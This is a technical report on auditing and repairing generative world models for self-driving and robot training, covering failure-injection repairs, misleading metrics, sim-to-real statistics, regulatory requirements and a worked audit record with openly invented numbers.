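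The researchers built eight variants like this from four simulated tasks. They chose goals that combined positions and actions in rare ways, and checked that the positions and actions, taken separately, were within the range of the training data. Then they tested five world models that work from pictures and three simpler predictors that receive the true positions of everything.

Even the predictors with true positions planned worse whenever the agent had to touch or push something, though they planned as well as before, or better, when it only had to move through free space. In the contact tasks, their prediction errors often grew by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. Better vision alone would therefore not solve the problem, although the models that worked from pictures generally lost even more performance. In a task with two rooms, these models predicted the new routes more accurately than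 the old ones and still planned worse, so a lower prediction error does not prove that a model has been repaired.

One explanation is that a model can fit its training data without learning what actions do. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of reaching state s′ from state s after action a, and let π(a | s) be the probability that the recorded agent chose that action. The recordings then follow

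T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da.

If the recorded agent nearly always did the same thing in state s, a model can learn the left-hand side, which doesn't contain the action, and still match the data. Nam and colleagues tested for this by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action a with each action a′ from a set A, and averaging the change in the model's prediction φ:

S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

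The score was lower in situations where the recorded agents' behaviour varied least. A low score doesn't prove a prediction is wrong, because some actions really do make little difference.

The same thing could happen in driving. Recorded drivers nearly always brake for a person in the road, so a model could learn that cars slow down near people, whatever the command. This would fit the most common way Vista and GEM avoided a recorded crash, which was for the camera car to leave the path supplied to it, but nobody has tested the explanation. An auditor could test it on an empty road and again with a person ahead, each time starting from one frame and commanding the car to brake in one run and hold its speed in another. If the two commands produce different speeds on the empty road but similar speeds near the person, the model is failing to follow commands near people, where following them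 matters most.

Nobody can record every combination, but Nam and colleagues argue that this may be unnecessary. If each thing's next movement depends on only a few variables, the model needs to have seen the relevant values of those few together. Recordings have to cover the car's speed and distance together because a pedestrian's decision to step back depends on both, but they can leave out combinations of the pedestrian's stride and the van's colour, which are probably unrelated. The *AnyGoal* tasks contain no streets or people, and each model learned from a single task, so the results don't show how common the problem is in large driving models.

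### Altering actions that worked

One way to supply missing combinations is to spoil an action that worked and see what really happens. CureWM, the method that *World Models Dream of Success* introduced in October 2026, does this for robot world models that developers have already released:

1. Take a recorded success and choose a moment to interfere, such as when the hand starts to carry the object.
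2. Keep the actions before that moment and alter the later ones in one of the six ways used by *MiraBench*, at several strengths.
3. Run the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
4. Use a kind of alteration for training only if its failure rate never falls as the alteration gets stronger.
5. Continue training the model on its original data together with the failed and the successful runs, without changing its design or training objective.

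The third step was essential because most altered actions still worked. In LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered runs in the test set succeeded. *MiraBench* skips this step, so the result adds to the doubts about its labels, although *MiraBench* used a different robot and different strengths of alteration.

The main experiments used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value, normally between 0 and 1, for how well the task will go. Optimism here is the share of failing runs with a value above 0.5, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with a value at or below 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Each "before" figure comes from a model that had the same number of extra training steps, but only on the original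 data.

| Set of tasks | Optimism, before → after | False alarms, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 31% → 38% | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 36% → 35% | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 57% → 59% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.48 → 0.49 |

The altered runs used for training all came from LIBERO-Goal, so the other rows measure transfer, which was modest for two sets and absent for the third. Even for LIBERO-Goal, the 30% is the best of four training runs, and the others gave 38%, 41% and 43%. Most of the demonstrations behind the test cases were also in the original training data, and only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations new to every model. On those 53, optimism fell from 28% to 11%, which is encouraging, but they come from just three demonstrations.

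The gain also depended on the kind of failure. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip, from 0.57 to 0.78 for letting go too early and from 0.41 to 0.72 for a bent wrist. For an arm that overshoots, it was already 0.88 and hardly changed. Before the repair, the model could detect an overshoot but not a weak grip, which gives some support to the idea that training on successes hides failures of force more than failures of position. The bent wrist doesn't fit this pattern, because it changes the hand's position and the model missed it too. The repair also nearly doubled the false alarms for bent wrists, from 35% to 68%.

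To test whether simply collecting more failures would work as well, the researchers let the released policy attempt the tasks 8,000 times, which yielded 238 failures, 62% of them on two tasks. They trained one model on 140 of these new failures and another on 140 altered runs that had failed. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful runs and 7,500 training steps. The average value for successful actions exceeded the average for failing ones by 0.014 in the model trained on new failures and by 0.124 in the one trained on altered runs. Training on the new failures had mostly lowered the values of good and bad actions alike.

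CureWM may have done better because an altered run shares its beginning with a success, which lets the model learn which change caused the failure. But the two sets also differed in the kinds and timing of failures. The test also favoured CureWM, because all 484 test failures were altered runs of the same six kinds. A test on fresh failures might have given a closer result.

In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, the researchers compared each predicted ending with images of the recorded success and failure. The unrepaired model's prediction looked more like the success for 27 of 30 failing actions, compared with 10 of 30 for CureWM. Three people also judged the predicted videos for half of these actions, without knowing which model had made them. They judged 8 of 15 failing actions to have succeeded in the unrepaired model's videos and none in CureWM's. The repair for the cup task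 did little for a second task, picking up a cube.

One limit on the method's use in a training world is that it improved the values more than the predicted images. On one set of 231 failures, optimism in the values fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of predicted images that looked like success fell only from 56% to 45%. An agent that learns from generated video would benefit mainly from the smaller improvement.

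Second, better predictions have not yet made robots more successful. Across the four LIBERO sets, the robot completed 96.6% of tasks with CureWM and 96.8% without it. In RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, 5,000 steps of training on altered grasps reduced successful drawer openings from 28 of 30 to 17 of 30, although longer training recovered most of the loss. Using the model's values to choose among candidate actions also gave no statistically established gain.

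### Pessimism that passes for repair

The last row for the LIBERO sets is the worst result, even though its optimism is by far the lowest, at 2.5%. The model predicts failure for almost every action, including 99% of those that succeed, so it would look excellent if judged only by how many failures it recognises.

A repair can produce the same illusion. Suppose a model gives a failing action a value of 0.6 and a successful one 0.7, and further training lowers every value by 0.3. The failure now falls below 0.5 and counts as recognised, but the success also falls below 0.5, so the model is no better at telling them apart. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on the order of the values.

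The CureWM study deliberately produced a milder case by labelling every altered run as a failure, including the 580 successful ones. On the failures used in training, the resulting model's optimism was 10%, better than CureWM's 17%, but its average value for successful actions there was only 0.15. On the held-out failures its optimism was 58%, nearly twice CureWM's, so anyone retesting only on the training cases would have picked the worse model.

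As with generated collisions, the remedy is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the share of failures recognised. CureWM raised this difference from −11 to +32 points on LIBERO-Goal but left it at about −2 on LIBERO-10.

### Practising on variants of rare events

A developer can also give the driving policy more practice with rare events. Minimax-regret training helps with hazards that seldom appear in a world, but they must appear sometimes. *World Engine*, from June 2026, finds situations that a policy handles badly and creates more of them. Its images come from reconstructed drives, and a generative model supplies only the traffic.

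The researchers started with a policy trained to imitate human drivers. They tested it on about half the training scenes in nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives, using a simple simulator that moved the car along its planned path among the recorded traffic. In 5,340 scenes the car hit something or left the road. They rebuilt these scenes from Gaussian splats, which let them move the vehicles and draw the view from new positions. A diffusion model then generated new paths for the surrounding traffic, including cut-ins and sudden lane changes. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning on 31,508 frames from these scenes, mixed with ordinary recordings. The reward covered safety, comfort and progress, with a penalty for departing too far from the policy's original behaviour.

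The main test used 288 rare four-second scenes from other recordings. A run succeeded if the car neither collided nor left the road. The researchers also tried simpler kinds of extra training. In the table, the ordinary-driving and progress scores run from 0 to 100.

| Extra training | Ordinary driving | Success in rare scenes | Progress in rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 |
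| Ordinary recordings | 87.7 | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Recordings of rare scenes | 88.5 | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive rare scenes, without generated traffic | 88.5 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Full *World Engine* | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

The fourth row shows a policy with blanket pessimism. Its success rate rose by more than 13 points, but the car made much less progress and got worse at ordinary driving. The full system reached a slightly higher success rate without those losses, which is the best evidence for it. Adding generated traffic did reduce progress by nine points compared with the row above.

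A gain of 15 points across 288 scenes is far too large to be chance. The researchers picked scenes that were hard for baseline models, which could make almost any other policy look better, but the policies trained on ordinary and rare recordings had no higher success rate than the original. A bigger concern is that the researchers trained and tested the policy in the same simulator, so it may have benefited from the simulator's errors.

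The project's website advertises a gain equivalent to 14 times more training data. That figure comes from extrapolating a curve well beyond the amount of data anyone trained on. The experiments directly show that the retrained policy beat one trained on more than twice as many recorded scenes.

Huawei, which helped to develop the method, also applied it to a production driving system trained on 80,000 hours of recordings. In simulation, cut-in collisions fell by 45.5% over 643 test cases. The website presents this as the fall in collisions generally, but collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare situations fell by only 15.8%, and moving-object collisions in nearly 11,000 ordinary cases fell by 13.2%. On the road, the retrained system covered about 200 km in Shanghai without a safety driver intervening, while the original needed one intervention. This is very weak evidence that retraining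 helped, because a system that needs an intervention every 200 km on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without one.

*World Engine* reports that its method can find only the kinds of failure that already occur in the recordings, and that its traffic model is least realistic for pedestrians, cyclists and others who don't follow lanes. As with other reconstructions, its images are also worse far from the recorded path, where the car may end up when it swerves around somebody. The method therefore suits cut-ins much better than the pedestrian and the van. The paper also reports that several rounds of training tended to destabilise the small policy used in the nuPlan tests.

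### Writing data for listed gaps

When a hazard is missing from the recordings, developers can build it in a conventional simulator and train the world model on the result. NVIDIA did this for *Cosmos 3*, with 264,000 clips of about 20 seconds each. A language model turned written descriptions into simulator scenes, and a program varied the time of day, clouds, road surface, vehicles and pedestrians up to ten times per scene.

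The clips in the set cover seven kinds of situation: cut-ins (32.9%), encounters between vehicles and pedestrians (21.1%), lane changes (12.9%), other pedestrian scenes (12.4%), bad weather (9.2%), steering around parked obstacles (8.8%) and emergency vehicles (2.7%). A similar list of hazards, with a quota for each, is a good way to plan a repair.

The people in the clips vary little, which the quotas don't show. About 88,000 clips fall into the two pedestrian categories, but the whole set uses only eight pedestrian models and three animations. If NVIDIA used all 24 combinations equally often, each would appear in about 3,700 clips. An auditor who counted clips would conclude that the gap was closed, but a world model trained on them could learn only three ways for people to cross the road.

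NVIDIA tested the data's effect on a smaller version of the model. Training on the synthetic driving clips alone lowered the model's score for driving videos on a general benchmark from 70.86 to 70.48, while training on a mixture of all five of NVIDIA's synthetic sets raised it to 71.19. The score for videos of people fell with every set, including one made to show digital humans, and NVIDIA concludes that simulators don't yet reproduce people's appearance and movement well enough. These changes are small, and none of the scores counts hazards, so the test doesn't show whether the driving clips filled the gaps they were meant to fill.

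NVIDIA also shows that the synthetic clips differ from the original training videos, as measured by a similarity network, and interprets this as evidence that the clips add something the videos lacked. They may, but rendered video can also look different just because it is computer-generated. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that unfiltered synthetic data can introduce artifacts or bias planners, and notes that the field has no standard way to measure how well such data cover rare events.

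### Retesting a repaired model

Developers can't use the cases that revealed a fault to test whether a repair worked if they also trained on them. Before the repair starts, the auditor should divide the cases by source, so that all clips from one street, drive or accident video are either available for training or kept for testing. Variants of a case should stay in the same group as the original. If a developer asks a language model for ten versions of an audit case and trains on them, the original is no longer a fair test.

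The held-out cases should include step-outs on new streets, to test the repair itself. They should also include a related hazard that the repair didn't target, such as cyclists emerging from behind vans. If the model improves only on the step-outs, the developer knows that the repair is narrow and that other hazards on the list need their own repairs.

The auditor also retests ordinary performance by repeating the unprompted counts, because a model trained on thousands of step-outs may now produce them too often, for example at every other van. The developer then trains a new policy in the repaired world and tests it outside that world on both routine and dangerous scenes, recording progress as well as collisions.

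Detecting a rise in false alarms takes more cases than people expect. An auditor needs about 700 safe cases for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31% to 38%, which is the rise CureWM showed on LIBERO-Goal. With 50 cases, a rise of that size would usually go unnoticed. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number needed somewhat. Developers should also repeat the training, since four runs of one recipe gave optimism ranging from 30% to 43%. They should report every run.

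If the repaired model fails on held-out cases, its developers will want to study those cases to find out why. The cases can then no longer serve as a test, so the auditor has to collect new ones before the next attempt.

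## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

After these tests, somebody has to decide what developers may do with the generated world, and the decision should cover one stated use. If a developer mixes generated step-outs into a large set of real recordings and a tenth of them end wrongly, the policy learns a little less, and later tests on a track can still catch a bad policy. There may be no later test to catch these errors if the developer cites the same world as proof that the car is safe.

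The auditor should set the pass marks before seeing any results. A stopping rule like the one in *WM-Cov* can show that more runs would add little, but the results may still have settled at an unacceptable level.

### Right on average, wrong case by case

The most direct check is to run the same policies in reality and in the generated world. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines a good evaluator as one that preserves the policies' ranking, success and risk profile. Most studies focus on ranking and success, and report a correlation between generated and real success rates, where 1 means that they lie on a straight line.

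The best recent result comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which compared six robot policies on the same 90 sessions, 540 runs in all, and used GPT-5 to judge the generated videos. The correlation with real success rates was 0.983. With only six policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to almost 1, which is still strong. Yin and colleagues got 0.877 from 20 real and 50 generated runs per policy. Some of the difference between their generated and real results is probably noise in the real tests, since 20 trials can leave a success rate uncertain by 20 percentage points either way. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), which used three batches of 20 scenes for each task and policy, extra training on the physical state of the scene raised the average correlation from 0.602 to 0.885.

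However, a constant error, such as 20 extra points for every policy, doesn't change the correlation. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) shows a similar problem in a small test, with five real and 11 generated runs per task and policy. The improved model tracked the differences between three policies better than an older one did, but both made the tasks too easy.

Even a correct average can come from the wrong runs. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed the recorded actions of seven policies in 105 episodes. The generated success rates were off by an average of only 4.76 percentage points per policy, but the model reproduced just a third of the real successes. The published percentages fit only one set of counts:

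| | Generated success | Generated failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 3 | 6 |
| Real failure | 7 | 89 |

The model generated ten successes and there were nine in reality, so the overall rates nearly match. But seven of the model's ten were false. Success was so rare that a program that always predicted failure would have been off by only 8.6 points on average.

*DreamTrue* (2026) has a similar discrepancy. Across 240 runs, its generated success rate was 0.42 points too high, equivalent to one run. Across the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, however, the average error was 7.08 points. If each combination had ten runs, at least 17 of the 240 had the wrong outcome. The baseline model's average error was 12.92 points, or at least 31 wrong outcomes on the same assumption, and it tended to show failed grasps as completed tasks. The reference was a physics simulator, so the study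 doesn't establish agreement with a real robot.

An auditor should therefore also report whether generated runs end in the same success or failure as the real ones, which *No Free Checker* (2026) calls outcome preservation. The report should give separate figures for real successes and real failures.

Agreement also depends on which policies are tested. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a simulator artifact. A policy trained inside the generated world is the most likely to do both, so the paired test has to include one.

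### What Waabi's 99.7% measures

Waabi, a company developing self-driving trucks, claims a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the formula:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Waabi recreates a recorded drive in the simulator, lets the same driving software drive again, and measures how far the simulated truck's path departs from the real one. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun, the company's chief executive, says the figure means predicting where everything will be to within 10 centimetres after the truck has advanced 30 metres, an error of about 0.3%. The simulated snippets last about 20 seconds. At 30 metres per second a truck covers 600 metres in that time, so the same percentage error would put it nearly two metres off by the end.

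Pairing tests is the right method, and Urtasun makes a good case for it. Two systems can brake hard equally often, one because it detects nonexistent pedestrians in crowds and the other because it misidentifies scraps of tyre. Comparing their averages would not reveal this difference. But *Simulator realism* calls the result "irrefutable evidence" without giving the number of paired tests or the spread of scores. Its five examples are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%.

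Distance is also a poor measure of danger. A truck that misses someone by 20 centimetres in reality and hits them in simulation could still score above 99%. If one scenario in 1,000 scored zero, the average would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. The company claims a 99.7% match between its truck's simulated and real paths, apparently in mostly ordinary driving, but that doesn't show that the simulator gets the pedestrian and the van right.

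### Correcting many generated runs with a few real ones

Real trials are accurate but scarce, while simulated ones are plentiful but biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine them in a method called SureSim. Testers run n trials both in reality and in simulation, from matching starting conditions, and N more in simulation only. In one version, the estimate of the real success rate is

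average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs + average of the N simulated results.

The pairs measure the simulator's bias, and adding their average difference corrects for it.

Suppose testers on a closed track drive a car at a dummy that emerges from behind a van. The car stops in time in 34 of 40 trials (85%). In generated versions of the same 40 trials it stops 38 times (95%), and in 2,000 further generated runs it stops 94% of the time. The estimated real stopping rate is (0.85 − 0.95) + 0.94, or 84%.

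The value of those 2,000 runs depends on which trials failed. The car hit the dummy six times in the real trials and twice in the generated versions.

| Evidence | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| The 40 real trials alone | 5.6 points |
| Combined, if both generated failures were also real failures | 4.8 points |
| Combined, if neither was | 6.9 points |

The two combined cases have the same averages and the same estimate, but the generated runs help in one and do harm in the other. Agreement on individual failures therefore has a practical value that can be calculated.

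In tests of two robot policies, SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20% to 25%. Badithela and colleagues also show a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulator to help. They used a physics-based simulator, while *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same statistics, used scenes rebuilt from Gaussian splats. The reduction might be larger or smaller with a generative world model.

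The method also requires testers to choose the real trials at random from the conditions the claim covers. If they sampled from all driving, 40 pairs would almost certainly contain no step-outs, and the correction would carry no information about them. For a claim about step-outs, they have to sample from step-outs, and repeat the paired trials when the policy changes.

By the rule of three, a safety claim that the car fails in fewer than 1% of avoidable step-outs requires 300 track trials without a failure. Reducing that number by a quarter would still leave 225 trials.

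### What regulators require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles in the European Union. Manufacturers can use simulation, but approval testing "may not be based solely on computer simulations", and the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. These include a pedestrian dummy crossing the lane at 5 km/h, but the only tests with an initially hidden pedestrian are for parking facilities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added tests with hidden moving objects, also for automated parking. Authorities may request extra scenarios, and the van scenario would be a good one to request for a robotaxi.

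An annex to the 2022 regulation sets out a credibility assessment, which covers a simulation's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Several of its requirements are awkward for a generated world:

- **Tolerance.** The manufacturer has to justify how far simulated and real results may differ. The annex gives no number.
- **Repeatability.** A model with random outcomes needs a measured variance and a way to repeat a run exactly, so a developer has to archive the noise.
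- **Versions.** The manufacturer must keep every version that produced certification data. A developer renting a hosted model may be unable to do this if the provider replaces it.
- **Scope.** The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulation to perform the same way outside them. That is hard to show for a learned model, which may handle cars well and pedestrians badly.
- **Uncertainty.** The manufacturer has to estimate the error from the data, the parameters and the structure of the model, if possible by comparing different kinds of model, and then add safety margins.

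The annex applies to any simulation model, including learned generators, although it never mentions them. It doesn't require a count of missing hazards or a test of collision recall, but an auditor can reasonably present both as evidence of accuracy and scope.

The newer United Nations rules follow the UN's New Assessment/Test Method, which combines virtual tests with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring of vehicles in service. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. One of the two texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026 because member countries could still object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within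 six months.

Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Virtual testing tools must also meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A June proposal would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Much is still undecided for learned generators. *ADS* lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in virtual testing, and a separate UN reference document on AI is not due until June 2027.

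Two voluntary standards give little guidance on how much evidence is enough. ISO 34502 doesn't apply to ordinary streets. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies on a safety case and sets no pass mark for simulators. Both first appeared before generated worlds were used for driving. So auditors have to choose and defend their own acceptance thresholds.

### When three models miss the same person

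Suppose the generator renders a pedestrian at dusk as a faint smudge beside a van. A labelling model from the same family doesn't recognise the smudge and marks the street as empty. The driving policy, which uses the same image encoder, drives through the smudge, and the reward program finds no collision in the labels. All three components agree, and a developer could easily take that agreement as confirmation that the street was empty.

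In *Towards Safe World Models*, an October survey that draws on 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared data and representations create such common-mode failures. They argue that a world model's value as an evaluator depends on its independence from the system it evaluates and on whether its simulated conditions cover the domain.

An auditor can partly measure whether the labeller and the policy's vision system make independent errors by running both on, for example, 200 real clips in which people have confirmed a step-out. If the labeller misses 30 and the vision system misses 40, both would miss about six of the same clips if their errors were unrelated. If both miss 25 of the same clips, they share a weakness, and watching those clips may reveal it. If most show children in dark clothes, for instance, the auditor should check how often the generator produces them.

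A labeller bought from another company is not necessarily independent of the generator, because both may have started from the same open model. The auditor should ask each supplier about base models, training data and filters. People, lidar recordings and hand-built simulators are more independent checks, though people also overlook indistinct shapes at dusk.

The survey sorts evidence by how directly it concerns the world model:

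- **E1** tests the world model itself, or its contribution to training or planning.
- **E2** tests a neighbouring component, such as a separate predictor of pedestrian paths.
- **E3** tests the whole system without isolating the world model's part.
- **E4** is background.

Wang and colleagues stress that these labels are not grades, and they separately record whether the evidence covers the model's predictions, the choice of plan, the machine's behaviour or its operation over time. The accident-trained driving model's 86% collision recall is E1 evidence, but only about predictions. If a finished car stops for a dummy, that is evidence about behaviour, but only E3, because the car may have learned to stop from real recordings. The developer can get E1 evidence by training a second copy without the generated clips and comparing the two.

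The survey also provides a template for claims, with fields for the operating conditions and versions, what the method changes, the measurement and test data, and the deepest consequence anyone has demonstrated. A claim with an empty field counts as incomplete. This is useful because a claim like "our simulator is 99.7% realistic" would leave most of the fields blank.

### A record for the pedestrian and the van

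The record below applies all this to one use. The numbers are invented, and many come from earlier examples. It uses 95% intervals, and every clip comes from a different scene.

Before testing, the auditor set two pass marks for endings. The interval for collision recall had to stay above 60%, and the interval for false collisions had to stay below 10%. The auditor made these marks strict because developers can't easily correct a false ending, but they can compensate for scarce step-outs by requesting more, and for people who yield too readily by prescribing some of their paths.

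| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Extra training data for one robotaxi policy, on residential streets at up to 50 km/h, day and night |
| Hazard | Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 3–40 m ahead |
| Versions | Generator, sampler settings, prompts and noise archived on 4 December 2026 |
| Unprompted | 16 confirmed in 80,000 approaches to a van; about 20 after correcting for missed cases (11–32), against 40 expected. Too rare |
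| On request | 48 valid clips from 100 night requests (38–58%), including 21 distinct, avoidable encounters |
| Endings | Collision generated in 31 of 40 recorded step-out crashes (62–88%) and 3 of 150 safe cases (1–6%). Pass |
| Reactions | When the car holds its speed, 4 of 200 generated people end up in front of it (1–5%), against 46 of 200 recorded people (18–29%). Too compliant |
| Pilot policy | Slowed in 93 of 100 separating scenes in CARLA (86–97%); stopped for a dummy in 34 of 40 track trials (71–93%) |
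| Independence | People labelled every ending. The clip detector and the policy share an image encoder, so people also measured the detector's misses on real clips |
| Known gaps | Few children, no wheelchair users, no heavy rain; nothing tested beyond ten seconds |
| Decision | Accept for training, on two conditions: developers add requested step-outs and weight them back to the real rate, and about a quarter of the added pedestrians follow paths that don't give way. The evidence does not support a safety claim |
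| Reopen if | The generator, sampler, prompts or filters change; the car gets new cameras or a new service area; a real step-out leads to a collision or near miss unlike any generated clip; the trained policy stops slowing beside vans in CARLA; or anyone proposes another use |
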